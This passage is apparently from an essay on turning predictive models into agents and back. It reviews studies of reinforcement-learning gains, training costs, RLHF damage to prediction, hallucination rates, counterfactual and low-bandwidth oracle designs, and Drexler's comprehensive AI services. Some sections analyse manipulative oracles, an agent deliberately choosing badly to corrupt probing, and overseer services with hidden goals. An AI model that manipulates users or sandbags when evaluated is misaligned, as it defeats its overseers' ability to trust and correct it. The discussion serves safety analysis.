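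Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach an agent new capabilities. Their evidence for a gain over the starting model is weak, since the trained model solved five questions that the starting model could not and failed one that it could, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation is stronger, since the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation could not, and the reverse was true of only one.

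In November 2026 Zhu and colleagues found a clearer advantage. On all four of their main tests, the trained model outperformed the untrained one at every number of attempts they tried. Their explanation resembles the arithmetic of accumulating errors, in that the untrained model can be extremely unlikely to produce a long series of actions even when each action is plausible. In command-line tasks, the trained model's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the untrained model as that model's own. But the trained model gave its own successful attempts, taken whole, a probability about e^228 times as high as the untrained model did. This figure covers the exact wording of the reasoning as well as the actions, so it greatly overstates how rarely the untrained model would succeed in some other way.

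### The price of training

Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to learn. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model learning to predict text can gain about 3 bits of information per token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether it passed or failed gains at most 1 bit in total. Ord adds that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit would supply more information, and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment.

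Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares using more compute at answer time with using more in training, based on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On a mathematics test, 100 times as much compute at answer time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimates that matching the full gain would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

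Further training could still cost less than search at answer time. By the same estimates, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance as much as tripling the tokens used for every answer. When reinforcement learning was about 1% of the cost of building a model, increasing it tenfold added less than a tenth to that cost, and the saving then applied to every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that leading companies were close to that point.

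Training also does not remove the need for compute at answer time. In one comparison, Ord found that most of the gain from turning a model into a reasoning model came from the trained model being able to use about 30 times as many tokens. Such a model has learned to search within its own reasoning, and that search takes compute every time the model is used.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer answers account for much of the gain but doubts the figure of 10,000, because the charts contain few points and OpenAI removed the scale from some of them. In another study, at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the improvement from each tenfold increase in computing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. A search that is too expensive for a converted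 system today may be affordable in two years, though the same fall in prices would also benefit an agent built for the job.

### An audit of training on predictions

In the sampling experiments, researchers try to get plans from a predictor without training it further. Another approach is to train a model to predict the results of actions better, in the hope that it will also act better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether any improvement in acting comes from the predictions.

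The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ALFWorld, a text game in which a player does household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. For each of 20,000 recorded moves, the model received the history, the current scene and the action taken, then generated eight predictions of what the player would see next. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to a target text and 0 otherwise. Training made the model more likely to produce the predictions that scored above their group's average.

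One version of the model trained on the true next observation. A second trained on real observations that belonged to other moves, so its targets were plausible but wrong. A third trained on rewards decided by coin flips. The researchers then had each version play every test task 64 times, giving it a list of permitted actions at each step.

| Training | Correct predictions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Steps with no valid action |
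|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained one but succeeded three times as often. Measured by first-attempt scores, random rewards produced 73% of the gain seen with true observations, and mismatched targets produced 89%. Correct information about the game made single attempts somewhat more reliable but did not increase the number of tasks the model could solve in 64 attempts.

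Without the list of permitted actions, training with true observations improved pass@64 less than training with mismatched observations or random rewards. Pass@64 was 1.1% without training, 52.9% with true observations, 70.8% with mismatched ones and 74.1% with random rewards. The order was the same in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, where the scores were 9.5% without training, 11.5% with true observations, 14.5% with mismatched ones and 16.0% with random rewards. In ALFWorld, true and mismatched targets also gave similar results under a different training method, in which the model imitated a copy of itself that could see the target.

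When Che and colleagues kept the real scores but shuffled them among the eight predictions in each group, pass@64 in ALFWorld fell from 83.9% to 71.5% for true observations and from 83.2% to 75.6% for mismatched ones. They infer that attaching each score to the prediction that earned it helps. This is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip result, because coin flips are also unrelated to the predictions, yet they gave the highest pass@64 of all. One possible reason is that eight real scores are often all the same, which leaves training nothing to strengthen, while eight coin flips are all the same only once in 128 times. The researchers report one set of results per condition, so part of the difference could also be variation between training runs.

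They then tried random rewards with a version of the model that can read images, on 201 tasks of browsing websites from screenshots. Pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, a gain of ten tasks (95% interval 1 to 19). Pass@1 rose only slightly, from 11.5% to 12.7%.

### Drawing out ability and creating it

Rewards decided by a coin flip contain no information about apples or microwaves, so they cannot have taught the model how the game works. The training inputs included records of a stronger model playing, but training strengthened only the model's own predictions. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better use of what the model already knew.

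The last column of the table suggests how. In 63% of its steps, the untrained model failed to produce an action that the game could carry out. An attempt lasted about 29 steps on average, so it contained about 11 working actions. After training with random rewards, an attempt contained about 20. The trained models also spent only 2% to 3% of their steps in loops, compared with 25% before training, and more often weighed one action against another. In one case, a model trained on mismatched observations reasoned that the microwave would not heat the apple, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave just in case. It worked, and the model finished the task. Trying an action and observing the result can make up for a bad prediction, at least in a simulated kitchen where failed actions do no damage.

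This supports Yue and colleagues' view that training draws out existing ability, but it also undermines the usual way of testing that view. Zhai and colleagues count a task as a new capability if the trained model can solve it and the untrained one can't in any number of attempts, which in practice they test with 64 attempts. By that test, coin flips count as creating the ability to do nearly a third of the tasks in ALFWorld. Pass@64 can rise merely because the untrained model kept wasting its turns. The gains that the Zhai and Zhu teams measured may be new capabilities, but the pass@k curves alone can't establish that.

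A predictor is easier to convert into an agent if it already has the ability and training only needs to draw it out. The training in ALFWorld took 622 steps on a small model and did not need correct data. This is a problem for a rule that permits predictors and forbids agents, because a test of the untrained model would have greatly underestimated what it could do after a little training.

It is uncertain whether this result holds for other models and tasks. Che and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters from one family, and the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it was not a pure predictor. A larger model that seldom produces an invalid action has less to gain from random rewards, and correct feedback may matter more for it. ALFWorld also has only a few types of task, and its kitchens behave much as a reader of ordinary text would expect. In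 an unfamiliar setting, a model could have little relevant knowledge to draw out. Che and colleagues cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

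## Turning an agent back into an oracle or a tool

Converting an agent into an oracle seems easy. For example, the owner of a self-driving car can disconnect the software from the motors and ask it for directions instead. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* concludes that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose only to communicate, and can outperform the tool whenever other actions help.

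In symbols, let T be the set of policies that only communicate, and A the larger set of all policies. If V(π) is how well policy π performs, then

max over π in A of V(π) ≥ max over π in T of V(π).

This is true of any set and a part of it, so the argument holds for the best possible agent and the best possible tool. But an owner has one particular agent, and the inequality does not show that this agent, with its motors disconnected, is as good as a system trained only to answer. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and has to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Training for action may improve planning, but conversion also requires that it has not damaged the agent's predictions, and that the agent does not use its answers to pursue whatever aims the training gave it.

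### Prediction after training on human feedback

In some older models, training did damage prediction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared base models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this kind of training, people judge a model's replies, and the training strengthens the kind they prefer. The researchers measured how well each model predicted nine collections of text, using

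perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | the tokens before it)),

where N is the number of tokens. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The RLHF versions consistently had higher perplexity than the base models on web pages, encyclopedia articles, news stories published after the models were released, and even conversations with chat assistants, which resemble what RLHF prepares a model for. The RLHF versions still did worse after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection.

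Perplexity alone could exaggerate the damage, because it heavily penalises a model that ranks the possible next words correctly but gives the first too much probability. The researchers therefore also had Llama 2 predict the last word of a story passage, and counted the wrong words it ranked above the right one. The average count rose from 6.2 to 8.6 in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 7.6 to 10.0 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The accuracy of the larger model's first guess fell only slightly, from 67.6% to 66.5%, but the smaller model's fell from 68.4% to 56.7%. Using a large converted agent may therefore do little harm if its owner wants only the single most likely answer, but more if the owner wants a full list of possibilities.

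Li and colleagues trace the loss to what they call implicit blueprints. They collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that base and RLHF models used equally varied wording overall. When they asked an RLHF model for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its replies contained the same long passages in the same order. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's replies to a prompt, while the base models' replies showed no such shared structure.

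A model that writes several hundred tokens towards one goal has to anticipate roughly what it will write later, and a few fixed points in the text make this much easier than keeping every continuation open. On this account, the model then gives too little probability to documents that lack them. The researchers argue that a model of fixed size can't avoid some such trade-off, because acting well requires little uncertainty about one's own later output, while predicting well requires preserving the real uncertainty in what other people write.

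The researchers' own measurements give some reason to doubt that the loss in predictive ability is unavoidable. When the RLHF models continued their own text, they gave their first choice of token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did. The RLHF models therefore treated the two kinds of text differently, and a model that can tell them apart could in principle plan its own replies and still predict what other people write. The researchers also did not remove the blueprints to see whether prediction recovered, so their explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

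The newer models that G. and Lindsey tested were also more confident on their own text, but this doesn't show whether they had become worse at predicting text written by others.

An owner who made the agent from a base model can avoid the loss by keeping a copy of the base model, but a customer who rents only the finished agent cannot. Li and colleagues suggest a system that switches between the two models, using the base model to simulate what might happen and the agent to decide what to do.

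### Calibration before and after training

An oracle's user also needs to know how far to trust each answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after training on human feedback. The average gap between the probabilities the model gave its answers and how often those answers were right rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

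Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that a simple adjustment could undo most of this kind of error. Suppose training raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer with a probability of 70% rises to 89%, and the only alternative falls from 30% to 11%. Raising the new figures to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling them restores the original probabilities. The owner needs some questions with known answers to find the right power, but after that the repair takes almost no further work.

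This repair never changes the ranking of the answers, so it could not have fixed the poorer rankings in Llama 2. It also requires access to the model's probabilities. Someone who sees only the text of an answer has to rely on whatever uncertainty the text expresses.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often they fail to admit this. Its test consists of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

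wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. In the autumn of 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, it was 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

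A low rate is not enough to make a good oracle, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives the approximate results for two models on 100 questions:

| Result | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
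| Wrong | 22 | 4 or 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about 24% of its full answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. The extra wrong answers may do little harm in an agent that can test its guesses, as a programmer tests code. They matter more in an oracle, whose user may have no other way to find the answer.

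These differences suggest that a model can be good at acting without guessing often. Carbon scored 60 on the company's overall index of ability, and Astra scored 62. Agent work, such as changing code in real repositories or carrying out scientific research in a terminal, makes up 60% of that index, according to the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. The comparison slightly favors Carbon, because another 5% of the index rewards not guessing, which adds about 2.4 points to Carbon's score relative to Astra's. Argon is weaker evidence, since it scored only 50 when the leading model scored 58.

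Guessing has also become less common while companies have been training models more heavily to act. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer in October 2026, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with those for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2.

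These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training a model to act. The models differ in size, in the text they learned from and in every later stage of training, and the published rates do not include the same model before and after it was trained to act. The rates also cover different questions for each model, because the questions a model fails depend on what it knows.

Scoring rules offer another explanation for the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies training them, a reason to attempt every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing. If the model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing pays on average when

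q − k × (1 − q) > 0, or q > k/(1 + k).

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, a guess is worth making only when its chance of being right is above 50%, and if it loses nine times as many, only above 90%. Two companies could therefore train equally capable agents that guess at very different rates because they chose different penalties. If scoring is the main cause, the owner of an agent that guesses too much could retrain it with a larger penalty, at a one-off cost.

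### Answers as a way of acting

An oracle can also give a false or unhelpful answer because that answer leads to a result it was trained to achieve. *From AGI to ASI* describes an oracle as an agent whose actions are text if the oracle interacts with a persistent world. Such an oracle has fewer ways of acting than a robot and less control over the results, but its answers still affect what happens next by influencing what people do.

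Suppose the motorway to the airport takes anywhere from 40 to 60 minutes, with all times equally likely, and a back road always takes 70. A traveller asks an oracle which way to go and how long it will take, and the oracle loses a point for each minute its forecast is off. It loses 5 points on average if it recommends the motorway and forecasts 50 minutes, but none if it recommends the back road and forecasts 70. The oracle therefore scores better by recommending the back road, which takes the traveller 20 minutes longer on average.

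This is how a goal of accurate prediction can become an incentive to control events. Ordinary software already influences events. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its routes change the traffic. A tool's summary can also steer its user by leaving out a plan's main drawback or presenting the plan as attractively as possible. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, as the users of coding agents did when they approved nearly every action.

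A particular model may not act on an incentive, and a system scored on a fixed set of past trips would gain nothing by recommending the back road. A converted agent is more worrying than a predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome, because disconnecting the agent's motors removes most of its means of acting but does not change its aims.

### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs that would give an oracle little reason or opportunity to manipulate anyone, even if it had goals of its own.

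A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 1%. If it does, the owner waits to see what happens, and a machine then compares the stored answer with the outcome. If it does not, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward whatever happens. In symbols,

reward = E × S(answer, outcome),

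where E is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy. Whenever E is 1, the answer has had no readers and so cannot have changed the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by predicting accurately what will happen if nobody sees its answer. It can't tell in advance which answers will be erased, so it has to answer every question this way.

This would deal with the oracle that favoured the back road, since it would gain nothing by influencing the traveller. It would also deal with Heitzig's self-fulfilling forecasts, since the oracle would report the chances the start-up would have if investors heard no forecast.

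The drawback is that users usually ask questions in order to act on the answers. If the oracle predicts a two-hour queue on the motorway and thousands of drivers stay at home, the road may be clear. The prediction would then be a useful warning but an inaccurate forecast. The oracle also can't estimate how well its own advice would work, because it is rewarded only when nobody receives the advice. The owner must be able to check the outcome, and must do without the erased answers. At an erasure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. If the question is how to prevent a disaster, losing even one answer could be unacceptable.

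A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list that people wrote beforehand. If the list has eight routes, the oracle's choice conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas a page of free text can convey thousands, enough for a persuasive argument or a harmful program. Before asking, people can check that none of the eight routes would be dangerous to follow. They score the oracle on each question separately, so it gains nothing by building up influence over many answers.

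This design works for a question such as which of eight compounds a laboratory should test first, when people can list the candidates but can't rank them. It provides no explanations and can never propose a ninth compound. A 3-bit answer can still steer events to some extent. If investors ask which of eight small companies' shares will rise most, they may make the answer come true by buying the shares it names.

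The limit also stops protecting anyone if the oracle answers often enough. The car in the earlier example queried its oracle 30,000 times on a fifty-minute trip. At 3 bits per answer, that is 90,000 bits. A system that chooses every steering movement is an agent, even if it chooses each one from a short list.

Both designs depend on what the oracle is rewarded for, so an owner cannot create either just by adding a filter to a finished agent. The owner would have to retrain the agent under the new rules, and would then need reason to believe retraining had replaced its old aims.

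### Recovering predictions from an agent's choices

Another approach is to infer an agent's predictions from its choices, without relying on what it says. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this is possible in principle for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

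The procedure gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a car is to skid when it brakes on a certain bend. The agent has to brake there 100 times and can succeed either by skidding at most k times or by skidding more than k times. Its first action, such as flashing the left or right indicator, commits it to one of these outcomes, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The engineer tries every k and looks for the point where the agent switches from betting on more than k skids to betting on at most k. If that happens at about k = 30, the probability of a skid is about 30%.

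The accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal of that length is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability P is then at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 6.8 percentage points. With n = 10,001, the limit falls to 0.7 points. For goals of that length, the error is at most about 2 points even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9). So even a mediocre agent must have learned an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

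The bound is much less helpful for rare events. If the true probability of a skid is 0.1%, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error could be nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the true probability. A safety engineer may care most about these events, and an agent can perform well without having learned them.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Driving breaks the first assumption when a lorry hides an obstacle, and the last when a crash destroys the car. The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities.

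They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about competence, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts for reliable agents. A full model of even this tiny world contains 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and estimating each one can take as many either-or choices as the goal has steps. The researchers leave methods that would work at a larger scale to future work.

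If somebody found such a method, it would produce an unusually trustworthy oracle, because a table of probabilities contains no persuasive text. The method would still depend on the agent trying its best during the questioning. An agent that deliberately chose badly would violate the assumption that it chooses competently, and the resulting table would be false.

The theorem is compatible with the finding that RLHF made models worse at prediction, because the two concern different kinds of prediction. Richens and colleagues show that an agent must be able to predict how its actions affect the goals it can achieve. Li and colleagues tested predictions of text in general, most of which has no bearing on a chat assistant's goals. The assistant may need to predict how a customer will react to a refund offer, but it can do its job well without being able to predict the next line of a news story.

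## Comprehensive AI services: whether separate capabilities combine into one agent

An owner who wants an agent may start from many narrow systems instead of one oracle. A company might have separate programs for translating, planning delivery routes and forecasting sales, each better than any person at its job. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of such systems and argued that there would be little reason to combine them into a single agent.

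He called the model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a page, and together the services cover every task people want done, including developing new services. Some services can be agents, such as self-driving cars, as long as their tasks are bounded. He contrasted CAIS with an "AGI agent", a single autonomous system that has all these abilities, pursues goals in the world and improves itself.

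### Drexler's argument

Drexler develops the argument over several chapters. In outline:

1. A broad ability consists of many tasks that need different knowledge.
2. Developers do best by building a component for each kind of task and then combining the components.
3. One further service can match each new task to the right component, and another can build a component where none exists.
4. Services can therefore do everything a single general agent could do.
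5. A collection of services is not itself one agent.
6. Building the single agent takes all the same capabilities, plus the work of integrating them into one autonomous system.
7. So there is little practical reason to build it.

The case for separate components comes partly from human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants, who learn their trades separately and in parallel because the trades have little to do with one another. Having one person do all three jobs would bring little benefit, even if one person could. A component can also learn from experience that the system using it never has. For example, driving records contain few cases of children chasing balls into the road, but children often chase balls in playgrounds. A self-driving car could therefore benefit from a separate model of human behaviour that had learned from both settings.

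For matching tasks to services, Drexler suggests a common technique from machine learning. A network turns every task and every service into a list of numbers, and training places each task near the services that do it well. If each list has length 1 when treated as an arrow in space, the closeness of two lists (their cosine similarity) is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

Suppose a request to caption a photograph has the position (0.6, 0.8). An image-description service at (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a chess program at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the request goes to the image service. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers for each position, and the online retailer Alibaba was already using such searches to match billions of products and customers. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a development service, which takes longer because it must train something new.

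This search finds a service for a task someone has already specified. It doesn't break a goal such as "open a branch in Lyon" into tasks, or detect partway through that the plan has to change. A coordinating service that could do both would do much of an agent's work.

### Whether a group of services is one agent

Drexler thinks the case for treating a system of several capable agents as one big agent is extraordinarily weak, although people who worry about AI often make this assumption. It ignores a client's ability to put the same question to competing services, or to ask one service to find fault with another's plan.

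The members' goals also don't have to add up to a goal for the group. Suppose three services vote on delivery routes A, B and C. The service that minimises time ranks them A, B, C. The service that minimises cost ranks them B, C, A, and the one that minimises accidents ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scoring of the routes could produce all three preferences, so the group has no consistent goal even though every member has one.

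The example shows that services need not form an agent, but it leaves open whether they could and how hard that would be. The circle disappears if the owner appoints a coordinator that weighs time, cost and accidents and picks a route. Drexler accepts that combinations of services could implement complex agent behaviours "up to and including those of unitary AGI systems", and that risky agent-like behaviour could also emerge from their interactions without anyone intending it.

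### Difficulty, cost or motive

Drexler's premise that building a single agent takes extra work bears most directly on conversion. He writes that to fit the AGI model, general abilities "must not only exist, but must be integrated" into a single autonomous, self-modifying system. In his view, earlier writers hid this work by imagining a box that contained general intelligence without explaining its contents. Those contents would have to do everything that a full range of services and their coordinators would do. Combining all of this in one agent also makes the agent's goals harder to get right, because one set of goals has to motivate every useful task and no harmful ones.

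Drexler's 2019 claim was partly about difficulty. He thought that services would grow out of ordinary research and development, whereas AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. But he also conceded that a comprehensive set of services would include building AGI agents, unless somebody prevented it. The better the services become, the less work people must do to combine them into an agent, since the services can do that work.

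The remaining argument is mostly about motive. Businesses and armies want translations, spacecraft designs and defences, and if services supply these, a single agent adds little that anyone would pay for. Yet Drexler doesn't expect the weak motive to hold people back. He cites scientific curiosity and the long-standing wish to build such a system, and writes that AGI will probably "be realized unless actively prevented". His argument therefore implies that powerful services will arrive first and can help people manage the agents that come later, but it gives no reason to think that conversion would stay expensive.

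### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with much of this. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. His main objection is that it is harder to make sure each service is safe by itself as services become more powerful, while less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

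Suppose a company wants a new malaria drug. It could give the whole project to one service, but a service able to run it would be about as hard to check as an agent. It could instead use a hundred small services, each predicting one property of a molecule. These are easy to check, but something still has to decide which properties matter, what to do when two predictions conflict, and when to abandon a line of research.

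Even if making services safer makes them harder to combine, as the dilemma holds, services of some middle size might be good enough on both counts. The dilemma is also framed in terms of a single quantity, power, whereas Drexler separates how much a system knows from how much it tries to do. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still only translate. On that view, a service can be very powerful and quite safe, as long as its task stays narrow.

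Ngo's best answer concerns the overseer, the service that assigns work to all the others. Its task is hard to keep narrow because it needs a broad understanding of the world and has to carry out and monitor plans over a long time. If it has goals of its own, it can use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well such a divided system would perform.

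He doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, update it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see where a service for understanding ideas would stop and one for writing essays would begin. Each handover between them would also have to be summarised in a message, which would lose information.

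Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, building those abilities once, in one system, would be more efficient, and it would be better still if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

### Training the whole system at once

Another objection, based on the recent history of machine learning, is that a composed system may lose information that a system trained end to end could learn to use. Engineers decide what each part of a composed system does and passes on, whereas end-to-end training adjusts the whole system according to its final result and lets it form its own internal divisions. For example, a car's vision component might label an object "pedestrian" and send only that label to the planner. If the pedestrian is looking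 at a phone, the planner can't slow down for that reason because the label doesn't include it. A network trained on the whole task could learn that the phone matters.

*How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who argued that deep learning had shown end-to-end systems to beat structured ones wherever they are possible. He pointed to computer vision and language, where this had already happened, and robotics, where it seemed to be happening. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

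Drexler asked what end-to-end training would mean for a system that does everything. Somebody would have to choose the inputs, the outputs and the measure of success for a machine that both drives and makes witty conversation. He saw no reason to expect that learning the two together would help, since researchers at the time struggled to transfer skills even between similar video games. He did not object to end-to-end training within a single service.

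In 2017 researchers built a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. Nobody assigned the experts their specialities, which emerged in training and were often peculiar mixtures of grammar and meaning. Drexler cites this as evidence that specialisation is natural even in tasks that look indivisible. Ngo would predict the same result, since he doesn't object to modules as such. He thinks that modules whose roles people have to specify, or even understand, will lose to modules that a system learns for itself. He remarks that if learned parts counted as services, each lobe of the human brain would count as one too.

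The two sides therefore agree that capable systems will have parts. They disagree about whether those parts will match tasks that a person could name, so that each part could be tested and replaced. Much of the safety that Drexler hopes for depends on such a match, because people can't check a part's work without knowing what the part is supposed to do.

### Firms and the size of services

Hanson calls this a question of lumpiness. A lump is a set of tasks that one system can do much more efficiently than several, and critics of CAIS expect very large lumps. Hanson compares their view to the old prediction, which he associates with Marx and Engels, that each industry would end up with one giant firm. Most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow so large.

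Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice between making and buying. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. This rule suggests that AI translation would remain a separate service, because a client can easily specify the job and judge the result. It also suggests that the same system would work out an essay's argument and write the essay.

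Hanson grants that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the software they replaced. But he thinks it is a vast exaggeration to conclude that much larger systems will have little structure, and points out that beginners usually overestimate how easy it is to write large unstructured programs.

One weakness of the analogy is that some of the limits on firms come from limits on people, who take years to train, have interests of their own and can supervise only so many others. Copying a trained model takes only a download. So the test of whether the job can be specified in advance seems to apply to AI better than the conclusion about size does. A later paper, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), also uses the growth of firms as a guide to groups of AI agents. It recommends asking how much one more agent adds to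 results and to costs, including maintenance.

### What general-purpose models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Since then, developers have mostly switched from building a new system for each language task to training one large model on a broad range of text and adapting it with instructions, examples or a little further training.

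A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system for one task costs $100 million to train from nothing. A general model costs $1 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $5 million. For N tasks, the totals in millions of dollars are

100 × N for separate systems, and

1,000 + 5 × N for adapted ones.

For five tasks, separate systems cost about half as much as a general model. The general model is cheaper from eleven tasks onward, and for fifty tasks it costs $1.25 billion, compared with $5 billion for separate systems. Once the general model exists, adding a task costs $5 million instead of $100 million, so services can spread to new tasks much faster than if each needed its own research programme.

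This reverses the order of work in Drexler's argument. He assumed that the capabilities would exist separately and that somebody would then have to integrate them. Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up better than anything else in the exchange, because translation, programming and legal knowledge develop together in a language model's single network, and developers do the extra work when they want a narrow service.

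In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about complexity, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought. He still saw no persuasive case for one powerful agent over a group of task-focused ones. He also pointed out that general ability makes it easier to produce specialists.

Specialised models can still be worth producing, because a large general model costs more to run. If a general model costs one cent per query and a small specialised one costs a tenth of a cent, a specialised model that costs $5 million to produce pays for itself after about 556 million queries. A popular translation service might reach that number quickly, while a tool for a few hundred lawyers never would. Some work, such as running a company, may need so much breadth that a narrower model would do it badly.

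Services adapted from the same general model are also less independent than Drexler's approach requires. He wanted competing services to review one another's proposals, which works only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers built from the same model may overlook the same flaw.

### One agent and several on equal budgets

Experiments with groups of language-model agents can test how much a system loses by dividing its work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In one kind of team, a coordinator divides the task among other agents and combines their results. In another, the agents debate as equals. The third is a hybrid of these two, and in the fourth the agents work separately and pool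 their answers at the end.

| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

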